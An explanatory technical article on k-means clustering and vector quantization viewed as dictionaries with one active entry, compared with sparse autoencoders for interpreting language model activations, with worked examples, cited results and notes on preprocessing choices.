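# Clustering and vector quantization as dictionaries with one active element

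## Activations, features and dictionaries

Clustering and vector quantization are related ways of describing a large collection of vectors by a short list of typical ones. Each vector takes the label of the nearest list entry, which then stands in for the vector. Both methods have roots in signal compression. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, also apply them to the vectors that a network computes between its input and its output. The more common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each vector as a sum of several entries from a list, whereas clustering uses exactly one.

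One entry may be nearly enough to describe a vector if the vectors fall into separate groups. But if each vector is a sum of many independent parts, one entry from a list of manageable length has to leave most of them out. Comparing the two methods therefore also tests ideas about how networks hold information.

### Activations

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Current language models use a kind of network called a transformer. For the token "bank" in "the river bank was muddy", a transformer starts from an embedding, a fixed vector for that token. The first layer uses this vector and the vectors of earlier tokens to compute a result, which it adds to the vector for "bank". The next layer does the same with the new sum. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum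 of the embedding and all previous layers' outputs the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

An activation is the vector $x$, of dimension $d$, that the network computes at one layer for one token. In Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the residual stream has $d = 512$ (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*).

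The 512 numbers need not have individual meanings. If we rotated the whole residual stream and adjusted every matrix that interacts with it, the model would behave identically, so nothing makes coordinate 17 a natural unit. Elsewhere in the network, an activation function acts on each coordinate separately. These coordinates, called neurons, might have meanings of their own, though a single neuron often has several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

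### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the text being in French or the current word being a noun. This definition is loose, and attempts to tighten it have not produced agreement. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three candidates in *Toy Models of Superposition*: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but warned against committing to a definition too early.

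The linear representation hypothesis adds a claim about geometry. Each feature $i$ has its own direction $w_i$ in the space of activations, and when several features are present at strengths $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, the activation is their weighted sum:

$$x = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \cdots$$

On this view, the activation for "bank" might be the sum of a vector for "noun", one for "singular" and one for "near water". The best-known evidence is that in word embeddings, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". Another argument is that most of the computation in a network is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction.

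It is harder to say how many features are present at once. In *StefanHex's Shortform*, a thread of notes on the forum LessWrong, interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim suggests about 30 to 100 for GPT-2. He takes the figure from sparse autoencoders, which already assume that activations are sums of features, so it cannot count as independent support for the hypothesis.

A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can contain grows exponentially with $d$. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use such nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too.

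Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network that maps a list $v$ of five feature strengths to two numbers, $h = Wv$, and then approximates the list as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When all the features were active most of the time, the trained network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

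Superposition works only while few features are active at the same time. Suppose the five directions have length 1 and lie 72 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, its two neighbours each read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. A negative bias $b$ and the ReLU can remove all four false readings, though the bias also lowers the true one. If the first and third features are both active at strength 1, their sum points exactly along the second feature's direction, with length 0.62. The two numbers in $h$ are then the same as if the second feature alone were active at strength 0.62.

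*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reworks the same model with features of equal importance and distinguishes cases by comparing the number of represented features with the number of dimensions. The represented features can stay at right angles as long as they don't outnumber the dimensions. Beyond that they have to overlap, and some features may still not be represented. These results don't establish what happens in a large language model, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their own toy results carry over to real networks.

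### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions, one can try to find the directions from the activations alone. A dictionary is a list of $K$ vectors $d_1, \ldots, d_K$ from which activations can be approximately rebuilt:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset and $z_i$ is the coefficient of entry $i$, which is zero when the entry is inactive. $K$ is the number of entries in the dictionary, and $L_0$ is the number with non-zero coefficients for a given activation. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with $K$ from 512 to 131,072 on 512-dimensional activations, but only a small fraction of the entries in any of them should be active on a given token.

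The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a hypothesis that activations have this form, and treats the case of $K$ much larger than $d$ as essential. The coefficients are hard to find in that case because there are $K$ unknowns and only $d$ known numbers, so many combinations of entries would fit. Requiring that few entries be active narrows the choice, but the exact search is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

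A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, replaces the search with a small network that guesses the coefficients in one pass. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself has no means of reading. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder and decoder are

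$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The encoder subtracts an offset from the activation, computes a score for each of the $K$ entries, and sets negative scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each entry by its score and adds up the results. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

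$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the coefficients, weighted by a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero. Cunningham and colleagues hold the dictionary vectors at a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink this penalty by making the coefficients small and the vectors long.

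The penalty controls $L_0$ only indirectly. It also shrinks coefficients that should be large, and $\lambda$ has to be tuned by trial. The TopK variant avoids these problems. Its encoder, $z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$, keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, so $L_0$ is $k$ by construction and the loss is just the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the basic design of encoder, non-linearity and linear decoder.

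The usual measure of how well a dictionary rebuilds activations is explained variance. For $N$ activations $x_n$ with mean $\mu$ and reconstructions $\hat{x}_n$, it is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert x_n - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert x_n - \mu \rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. Gao and colleagues report the fraction itself, as normalized mean squared error, so lower is better in their results.

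### Clusters and codebooks

K-means is the standard method of clustering. It takes a set of vectors and a number $K$, divides the vectors into $K$ groups, and represents each group by its mean, the centroid. The aim is to make the total squared distance between the vectors and their centroids as small as possible. The centroids form a dictionary with $K$ entries and $L_0 = 1$. (The "k" in k-means is thus the size of the dictionary, whereas the "k" in TopK is the number of active entries.)

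The procedure came from telephone-era work on pulse-code modulation, which turns a continuous signal into digits by measuring it at regular intervals and rounding each measurement to one of a fixed set of levels. The levels should be closer together where the signal spends more of its time. Earlier work had shown that when there are very many levels, their density should be proportional to the cube root of the signal's probability density. In *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*, Lloyd (1982) derived conditions for placing any finite number of levels, a method he had proposed at Bell Labs in 1957. Wikipedia's *k-means clustering* (2022) traces the idea to Hugo Steinhaus in 1956 and the name to James MacQueen in 1967.

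Vector quantization applies the same rounding to whole vectors. Gray's *Vector Quantization* presents it as an extension of pulse-code modulation to vectors and surveys its use in compressing speech and images. The sender and receiver share a dictionary, called a codebook, whose entries are called codes. The sender transmits only the index of the code nearest to the vector, and the receiver looks up that code. With 1,024 codes, the index takes ten bits, while a vector of 512 numbers at sixteen bits each takes 8,192. A compression engineer judges the codebook by the difference between the original and reconstructed vectors, and does not need to know what any code means.

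### An early reading of a network through clusters

Researchers were interpreting clusters of network activations long before transformers. Elman (1990) trained a recurrent network, which receives its own previous hidden state along with each new input, to predict the next word in a stream of 10,000 two- and three-word sentences built from a 29-word vocabulary. The words' input vectors were all at right angles to one another, so nothing in the input marked "cat" and "mouse" as similar. After training, Elman froze the weights, ran the 27,354-word stream through once more, and stored the 150 hidden activation values at each word. He then averaged these vectors for each vocabulary word and built a tree in which the most similar words join first.

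The tree split into verbs and nouns. Verbs divided according to whether they always, sometimes or never take an object, and nouns into animate and inanimate, with further branches for humans, animals, food and breakable things. Elman had given the network none of these categories. But Tony Plate pointed out to him a problem with the averaging. Words of one category follow similar words, and the hidden state depends heavily on what came before, so the averages could be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman therefore also clustered the individual occurrences of each word. That tree was too large to print, but he reports that it had the same upper structure and that no occurrence of a word fell into another word's branch.

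Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had already applied cluster analysis to the same kind of network, trained on strings from a finite-state grammar. Such a grammar is in exactly one state at any moment, so one label per activation is a natural description. That description fits Elman's sentences less well. Within the branch for "boy", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped apart from those at the end, and the branch for "girl" had the same division. Elman remarked that one word's occurrences are arranged relative to one another much as another word's are. A tree of clusters has to repeat the division for every word, whereas a single direction for sentence position, added to each word's own vector, would represent it for all of them. Elman wrote of regions of space, and his results are compatible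 with both clusters and a shared direction.

### Sums or clusters

In his StefanHex notes, Heimersheim observes that sparse autoencoders explain most of the variance in language model activations. He asks whether this is a sign that activations are sums of sparse features, or whether the data might merely fall into clusters that the autoencoder finds. He at first considered the compression of 512 dimensions into about 100 active entries fairly solid evidence for sums.

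Activations made of a few features occupy a set of intersecting flat subspaces, and the space between them is mostly empty. Heimersheim illustrates this with eight features in a three-dimensional space. If one feature is active at a time, the activations lie along separate lines, and if two are active, they fill planes, one for each pair. Clustered data would instead form clumps, and the position of one clump need not follow from the positions of the others.

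Good reconstruction alone does not show whether activations fall into clusters or are sums of features. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with unlimited entries, only one of them active, could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having an entry at every point, without revealing any structure in them. An SAE with few entries can also serve as a clustering method. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses TopK dictionaries of 5 to 50 entries to sort sentences by the kind of reasoning in them. Heimersheim proposed running ordinary k-means on the activations and comparing its reconstruction with an SAE's. If a dictionary with $L_0 = 1$ explained about as much variance as an SAE with many active entries, the SAE's score would be poor evidence that features combine by addition.

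## How a dictionary with one active element encodes an activation

K-means and sparse autoencoders are both ways of tackling one problem, sparse coding. Write the dictionary as a matrix $D$ whose $K$ columns are the entries, and leave out the fixed offset for now. For an activation $x$, the task is to find the coefficients $z$ that solve

$$\min_z \lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert z \rVert_0 \le s$$

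Here $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero coefficients, so $s$ is the highest $L_0$ allowed. Learning a dictionary means adjusting both $D$ and the coefficients to minimise the same error summed over many activations.

This search is NP-hard in general, but it is easy at $s = 1$ because a computer can try every entry. At $s = 2$, a dictionary of 16,384 entries has 134 million pairs to try.

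### A fixed coefficient gives k-means

If the one non-zero coefficient must equal 1, then $Dz$ is a single column of $D$, which is one dictionary entry. The error is the squared distance from $x$ to that entry, so the best choice is the nearest entry. Once each activation is assigned to an entry, the best new value for an entry is the mean of its activations, because the mean minimizes the total squared distance to them. Minimizing the total error over both the entries and the assignments is therefore the k-means problem, and the entries are the centroids.

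Researchers in signal processing knew this link well before anyone trained SAEs on language models. In *K-SVD*, Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) described clustering as an extreme case of sparse representation and designed their dictionary-learning algorithm as a direct generalisation of k-means. K-SVD alternates between two steps. The first holds the dictionary fixed and uses an approximate search to find coefficients for each training vector, with at most $s$ of them non-zero. The second revises the entries one at a time. For each entry, it takes the training vectors that use that entry, subtracts what their other active entries contribute, and fits one new direction, with new coefficients, to what remains. The fit uses a singular value decomposition, which finds the column and row whose product best approximates a table of numbers.

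At $s = 1$, each vector uses only one entry, so K-SVD has no contributions from other entries to subtract, and updating one entry doesn't affect the update of another. If the coefficients must also equal 1, the best new entry is the mean of the vectors that use it, and K-SVD is exactly k-means.

### A free coefficient gives gain-shape quantization

Now let the coefficient take any value $a$. For a given entry $d_i$, the best value and the error it leaves are

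$$a = \frac{d_i \cdot x}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}, \qquad \lVert x - a d_i \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - \frac{(d_i \cdot x)^2}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}$$

The length of $d_i$ no longer matters, since $a$ can make up for it. The best entry is the one whose line through the origin passes closest to $x$. In vector quantization this is called gain-shape coding, with the entry as the shape (a direction) and the coefficient as the gain (an amplitude). Aharon and colleagues point out that K-SVD at $s = 1$ trains such a codebook.

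Suppose a dictionary has two entries, $c_1 = (4, 0)$ and $c_2 = (0, 3)$, and the activation is $x = (2, 0.5)$. The squared distance from $x$ is $2^2 + 0.5^2 = 4.25$ to $c_1$ and $2^2 + 2.5^2 = 10.25$ to $c_2$, so plain k-means returns $(4, 0)$ with a squared error of 4.25. If the encoding also includes an amplitude, the best coefficient for $c_1$ is $8/16 = 0.5$, which gives the reconstruction $(2, 0)$ and reduces the squared error to 0.25.

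The improvement requires one extra number per activation. K-means with $K$ entries encodes an activation as just a label, so it can return only $K$ different vectors, while gain-shape coding can return any point on $K$ lines. Both have $L_0 = 1$, but a comparison between them has to account for the extra number.

The amplitude also makes the coding depend on where the origin is. If we add the same vector to every activation and every centroid, k-means gives the same groups as before, but gain-shape coding gives different results because its lines through the origin do not move with the data. Heimersheim's code for comparing k-means with SAEs implements both kinds of coding. One version returns the nearest centroid. The other subtracts the mean of the data, runs k-means on the result, rescales every centroid to length 1, picks the entry with the largest dot product and keeps that dot product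 as the amplitude. Its directions come from ordinary k-means rather than a K-SVD step, so a better gain-shape dictionary of the same size may exist.

K-SVD coefficients can be negative, so one entry can represent two opposite directions, whereas an SAE with a ReLU needs two entries.

### The nearest centroid as a linear encoder

An SAE's encoder computes a score for each entry from a dot product, whereas k-means compares distances. The two are closer than they look. For a centroid $c_i$,

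$$\lVert x - c_i \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\, c_i \cdot x + \lVert c_i \rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every centroid, so it cannot affect which one is nearest. Dropping it and dividing the rest by $-2$ leaves a score that is largest for the nearest centroid:

$$s_i(x) = c_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert c_i \rVert^2$$

This is a linear encoder with weights $c_i$ and bias $-\lVert c_i \rVert^2/2$, followed by a top-1 step that keeps only the largest output. The encoder uses the same vectors as the dictionary, as in the original TopK autoencoder from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), whose encoder matrix is the transpose of its decoder matrix.

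In the example, the scores are $8 - 8 = 0$ for $c_1$ and $1.5 - 4.5 = -3$ for $c_2$, so $c_1$ wins with a score of 0. A TopK autoencoder would use that score as the coefficient and return the zero vector. K-means uses the scores only to choose an entry, then sets the coefficient to 1.

Without the bias, long centroids are chosen too often. A second activation, $y = (1.2, 1)$, is nearer to $c_2$, at a squared distance of 5.44 against 8.84, but its dot product with $c_1$ is 4.8 and with $c_2$ only 3. The bias corrects this by subtracting 8 from the first score and 4.5 from the second. If all the centroids have the same length, the bias subtracts the same amount from every score, so dropping it changes no assignments. If two neighbouring centroids differ in length, dropping it moves the boundary between them, and activations between the old and new boundaries are assigned to the other centroid.

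The table below compares three rules on the two activations, whose coordinates are $x_1$ and $x_2$. The condition for the last rule holds when both coordinates are positive.

| Rule | Chooses $c_1$ when | Result for $(2, 0.5)$ | Result for $(1.2, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | $4x_1 - 3x_2 > 3.5$ | $(4, 0)$, error 4.25 | $(0, 3)$, error 5.44 |
| Largest dot product, no bias, coefficient 1 | $4x_1 > 3x_2$ | $(4, 0)$, error 4.25 | $(4, 0)$, error 8.84 |
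| Centroids rescaled to length 1, amplitude kept | $x_1 > x_2$ | $(2, 0)$, error 0.25 | $(1.2, 0)$, error 1 |

The last rule has the lowest error on both, but it moves $y$ into a different group from the one k-means would choose.

### How the two methods divide up the space

The nearest-centroid rule divides the space of activations into $K$ flat-sided regions called Voronoi cells, and k-means gives every activation in a cell the same output.

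A TopK SAE also has flat-sided regions, though of a more general kind. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, prove that they form a power diagram. In a power diagram, each centre $\mu_i$ has a weight $\alpha_i$, and a point $x$ belongs to the centre with the smallest value of

$$\lVert x - \mu_i \rVert^2 - \alpha_i$$

A larger weight $\alpha_i$ gives a centre a larger region. Expanding the square as before shows that this rule is a top-1 encoder with encoder weights $\mu_i$ and bias $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_i \rVert^2$. If all the $\alpha_i$ are equal, the result is a Voronoi diagram and the bias is the k-means bias, apart from a shared constant. Dropping the bias is equivalent to setting $\alpha_i = \lVert \mu_i \rVert^2$, which in the example gives $c_1$ a weight of 16 and $c_2$ a weight of 9.

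In a power diagram, a centre that lies between other centres loses its cell if its weight is low enough, and its entry is then never chosen for any activation. A centre at an outer corner of the set always keeps its cell, however low its weight. Voronoi cells can't disappear this way because each one contains its own centre, though a cell may contain no data.

The version of TopK that Gao and colleagues trained has no per-entry bias. Its scores are $w_i \cdot (x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})$, where $w_i$ is the entry's row of encoder weights. Doubling the distance from $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ to $x$ without changing the direction doubles every score, so the order stays the same. With one active entry, the regions are therefore cones that meet at $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$. Two clusters that lie in the same direction from $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ but at different distances fall into one cone, and only the amplitude distinguishes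 them. K-means can give each cluster its own label.

With $k$ active entries, each region corresponds to a set of $k$ entries. A dictionary of 512 entries with two active has up to 130,816 regions, and a ReLU SAE of the same size has up to $2^{512}$, one for each pattern of active and inactive entries. The autoencoder can't place these regions independently. Budd and colleagues show that each region's centre in the power diagram is the average of the encoder weights of its active entries, so moving one entry moves every region where it is active. K-means can place each centroid independently, but it has only $K$ regions.

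Within a region, the SAE's output is an affine function of the activation, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The outputs lie along a line when one entry is active, in a plane when two are active, and so on. K-means maps every activation in a region to the same point.

### SAEs between k-means and local principal components

Budd and colleagues describe SAEs as a generalisation of what they call a k-means autoencoder. Its encoder outputs a vector with a 1 in the position of the activation's region and zeros elsewhere, and its decoder multiplies this vector by a matrix of centroids. The reconstruction error is then the k-means objective. An SAE lets the coefficients vary within a region and can have more regions than dictionary entries.

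They then ask how accurate an autoencoder could be if it could use any affine map in each region. For region $i$ with mean $m_i$, they prove that the best map is

$$\hat{x} = m_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{r_i} \big(u_{i\ell} \cdot (x - m_i)\big)\, u_{i\ell}$$

The vectors $u_{i1}, u_{i2}, \ldots$ are the region's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. $r_i$ is the number of these directions along which the variance exceeds $\lambda$, the penalty for each coefficient. If there are none, only the mean remains, and the method is again k-means with constant outputs. The best piecewise affine autoencoder is therefore a clustering with a local correction, much like the mixtures of factor analyzers used in statistics.

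An SAE can't match this in general because its regions share dictionary vectors. Budd and colleagues see this sharing as giving up some accuracy for interpretability. In the local method, the first coefficient in one region is unrelated to the first coefficient in another, whereas an SAE entry is the same vector wherever it is active. The theorem establishes the loss of accuracy, but whether the shared vectors have clear meanings is an empirical question.

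The comparison also favors the local method because the penalty counts active coefficients but not stored vectors. An SAE with 512 entries, two of them active at a time, stores 512 dictionary vectors. A local method with the same 130,816 regions and two directions in each would need to store 130,816 means and 261,632 directions.

Budd and colleagues checked the ordering on 100 points in a plane, drawn from three clusters. A TopK SAE had a lower mean squared error than k-means but a higher one than k-means with one principal component per cluster. Data with three clusters in two dimensions is very different from a language model's activations.

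### The best autoencoder with one active entry

The best solution for a TopK SAE with $k = 1$ reconstructs activations at least as well as the k-means solution, and usually better. The SAE can use the k-means centroids, measured from $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and rescaled to length 1, as both its encoder weights and its dictionary. Each centroid then lies on the ray that its own dictionary entry can reach, so the nearest point on any of these rays is no further from $x$ than the nearest centroid is. This holds for every activation, not just on average. Training could then improve the directions further.

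So if a top-1 SAE explains less variance than k-means with the same number of entries on the same data, it has not been trained well enough. But even the best top-1 SAE may group activations differently from k-means, as the activation $(1.2, 1)$ shows.

The encoder can be an obstacle to finding the best code when several dictionary entries are active, but not when only one is. The coefficients that an SAE's encoder estimates may be worse than the best ones for the same dictionary. The resulting difference in loss is called the amortisation gap, because the SAE learns one function for all activations instead of solving a new problem for each. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough to produce the best code for each activation and training succeeds in making it do so.

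For two or more active features, the usual encoder fails the first condition. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, consider $N$ features in a space of $d < N$ dimensions and an encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU. Suppose the encoder is right whenever a single feature is active, so that the feature's own score equals its strength and every other score is zero or negative. Since the layer is linear, the scores when features 1 and 2 are active together are the sums of their separate scores. If feature 2 gave entry 1 a negative score, entry 1's coefficient would be too low when both were active. The same holds for every pair, so for the encoder to be right on pairs too, all the other features' scores must be exactly zero whenever a single feature is active. That requires $N$ independent scores, and a linear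 layer can't produce them from only $d$ numbers.

The proof relies on adding two features, so it doesn't apply when only one can be active. In that case the linear encoder can be exact. The k-means score gives the nearest centroid for every activation. When dictionary vectors have length 1 and coefficients are non-negative, the entry with the largest dot product is the best one, and that dot product is its best coefficient.

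The theorem concerns the worst case. O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier work proved that simple encoders can recover most randomly drawn codes if their weights start close to the true dictionary. In their own experiments, simple encoders also fell short on typical data. With 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active at a time, the correlation between recovered and true coefficients was over 10% higher for an iterative search than for the SAE. On activations from GPT-2 Small, adding a hidden layer to the encoder reduced the normalised error from 0.061 to 0.055 and the average $L_0$ from 35.7 to 31.1. The iterative search had a higher error there, 0.070, but it used only about 19 active entries, not counting tiny coefficients, and they had not optimised it for that scale.

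### What training reaches

The second condition is the quality of the training. In a top-1 autoencoder, only the winning entry contributes to the output, so for each activation only that entry's weights receive a gradient. If an entry never wins, its weights are never updated.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example of training stalling at an imperfect solution. Two features point along $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, only one is active at a time, and the autoencoder has two entries. The perfect solution gives each feature its own entry. Suppose instead that entry 1 has encoder weights $(1, 1)$ and dictionary vector $(0.5, 0.5)$, and that the weights of entry 2 are all zero. Entry 1 is selected for both features and returns $(0.5, 0.5)$, with a squared error of 0.5 for each. The gradient is zero, so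 gradient descent doesn't change the weights. The example proves that training can stall at such a point, but not how often it gets there.

K-means can get stuck in the same place. If one centroid is at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the other at $(0, 0)$, both data points are nearer to the first, which is already at their mean. Aharon and colleagues prove that k-means never increases its error at any step and so converges to a local minimum, but they warn that both k-means and K-SVD can end up in poor ones. They found it very effective to replace rarely used entries with the training vectors that the dictionary represents worst.

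*SAEs you can see*, a post on LessWrong, trained top-1 autoencoders on points in a plane, in four arrangements of 5 to 18 known clusters. It first converted each point into 100 numbers that measured its closeness to 100 fixed anchor points, and gave the autoencoder as many entries as there were clusters. Because entries died easily, the loss had an extra term that pushed dead entries towards badly reconstructed points. In the median run, the autoencoder sorted five round clusters and ten oval ones almost perfectly. It confused several clusters in a grid of 18, and it divided lollipop shapes into heads and sticks at the wrong place.

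Some of the errors came from the encoder, which often assigned points at the edges of a cluster to the wrong entry even when the dictionary vectors matched the clusters well. The author then ignored the learned encoder and assigned each point to the dictionary vector with the largest dot product. Because these vectors all had length 1, this rule picks the nearest entry without needing a bias. Together with more anchors and a wider measure of closeness, it gave good results even on the grid. The learned encoder thus did worse than a simple linear rule it could have represented. The post doesn't compare these results with k-means, so we don't know whether k-means would have sorted the same points more reliably.

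Part of the difficulty may be that gradient descent changes the encoder and the dictionary at the same time, whereas k-means alternates between assigning activations to groups and averaging each group. Budd and colleagues propose a similar alternation for SAEs. Their method updates the encoder by gradient descent, then holds it fixed and solves exactly for the best dictionary, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. For k-means codes, which have a single coefficient of 1, the solution is the mean of each group. The method outperformed plain gradient descent when training data were scarce, but they prove convergence only for a version that also solves the encoder step exactly.

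## Fitting clusters to stored activations

Researchers usually cluster activations after the network's training has ended. They run the network on a body of text and store the activations from one layer in a table of $N$ rows and $d$ columns. They then run k-means on this table alone, without changing the network or using its predictions.

### Lloyd's algorithm

The standard method, Lloyd's algorithm, starts with $K$ initial centroids. It then alternates between an assignment step, which puts each activation in the group of its nearest centroid, and an update step, which moves each centroid to the mean of its group. The algorithm stops when an assignment step leaves every group unchanged. This always happens eventually, because the error never rises and $N$ activations can form only finitely many groupings. On clustered data, most of the improvement comes in the first dozen rounds, so many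 programs stop earlier, when the error is barely falling.

The clusters the algorithm finds depend on the starting centroids. For example, the points $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(4,0)$ and $(4,1)$ are the corners of a long rectangle. With $K = 2$ and starting centroids $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, the algorithm groups the two left points and the two right points, with a total squared error of 1 and 94% of the variance explained. If the starting centroids are $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$, it groups the two bottom points and the two top points. The centroids move to $(2,0)$ and $(2,1)$, but every point is already in the group of its nearest centroid, so the algorithm stops with an error of 16 and 6% of the variance explained.

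A common way to start is to pick $K$ data points at random as the initial centroids. In the rectangle, this has a 1 in 3 chance of giving the bad start. K-means++, which David Arthur and Sergei Vassilvitskii proposed in 2007, picks the first centroid at random and each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centroid already picked. If the first centroid is $(0,0)$, the other three points have squared distances of 1, 16 and 17, so the chance of the bad start falls to 1 in 34.

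Even careful initialization guarantees only a reasonable result. Finding the best clustering is NP-hard, even for two clusters, so nobody can check how far a fit to a language model's activations is from the best one. The usual precaution is to run the algorithm several times. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) ran k-means from three random seeds and scored each run by how much a model's confidence changed after the direction of the assigned centroid was removed. For three models on three data sets, the scores varied by 0.003 or less between seeds. The average effect was therefore stable, but many individual clusters could differ between runs without changing it.

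### What a fit costs

Each assignment step compares $N$ activations with $K$ centroids in $d$ dimensions, which takes about $NKd$ multiplications. The update step needs only $Nd$ additions. Heimersheim's script fits up to 16,384 clusters to 100,000 activations from Pythia-70M, each with 512 numbers. With 16,384 clusters, one round takes about 840 billion multiplications for the assignment and 51 million additions for the update. An SAE encoder with the same number of entries would need about as many multiplications for one pass over the same activations.

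Yu and colleagues timed k-means on activations of 2,048 numbers from the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B. Between 10,000 and 500,000 activations, the running time rose from about one minute to about seven, and peak memory from 1.8 to 17.5 gigabytes. They also timed agglomerative clustering, which builds a tree by repeatedly joining the most similar groups. It took about three and a half hours for 100,000 activations, used 229 gigabytes for 200,000, and failed on larger sets. The method compares every pair of activations, and 200,000 activations form 20 billion pairs. (The memory figures are for graphics memory in the case of k-means and main memory in the case of the tree.)

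A large $K$ also needs enough data. Heimersheim fits 16,384 clusters to 100,000 activations, or about six per cluster, so each centroid overfits its members. Suppose the activations in a region vary around its true centre with variance $\sigma^2$. The $n$ training members lie at an average squared distance of $\sigma^2(1 - 1/n)$ from their own mean, and new activations lie at $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$. For $n = 6$, the error on new activations is 1.4 times the training error. Heimersheim's script avoids underestimating the error by measuring it on another 100,000 activations. But it shuffles activations from all passages together before splitting them, so neighbouring tokens from one passage can end up in both sets.

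### Choices before clustering

Several decisions about the stored table affect the clusters as much as the algorithm does, and most of them discard something.

One choice is which token positions to keep. Heimersheim's script keeps all 128 positions of each passage, including the first. A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, leaves out the first position, drops documents shorter than 512 tokens and cuts the rest at 512. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) leaves out the marker token that opens each text. The first position matters because in many transformers its activation vector is far longer than the others and nearly the same for every text. Suppose that first-position activations make up one in 128 of the total, all lie at the same point, and are ten times as far from the mean as a typical activation. They would then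 account for 44% of the variance, and a single centroid could explain all of that. Leaving them out makes the score a better measure of how well the dictionary fits ordinary tokens, but the dictionary then has no entry for a position that the network uses.

Subtracting the mean makes no difference to k-means with Euclidean distance, but it strongly affects cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between vectors as measured from the origin. Residual-stream activations share a large common offset, so without centring they all point in much the same direction. For example, the vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.98. After we subtract their mean, $(10, 0)$, they point in opposite directions and their cosine is $-1$. If we store the mean, we can add it back to recover the original activations, but the angles between centred activations depend on the texts used to compute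 it.

Rescaling each centred activation to length 1 loses information. Two activations in the same direction from the mean, one at distance 1 and the other at distance 10, become identical. Rescaling also magnifies small differences near the mean, so the centred activations $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$ end up as far apart as $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$. Rumbelow discards length on the working assumption that features are directions, so the angle between two activations should determine how similar they are. Length may still carry information, such as how strongly a feature is present.

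For two vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1, Euclidean distance and cosine rank neighbours identically, because

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

This equivalence fails for k-means because its centroids can differ in length. The mean of several unit vectors is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way, so a tight cluster has a longer centroid than a loose one. For example, if an activation of length 1 is at the same angle from centroids of length 0.9 and 0.5, the nearest-centroid rule assigns it to the tight cluster when the cosine of that angle is above 0.7 and to the loose one when it is below. Spherical k-means removes this effect by rescaling the centroids to length 1 after each update. Yu and colleagues run k-means on the activations without rescaling them and then assign new tokens by cosine, so a token can land in a different cluster from the one k-means would assign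 it to.

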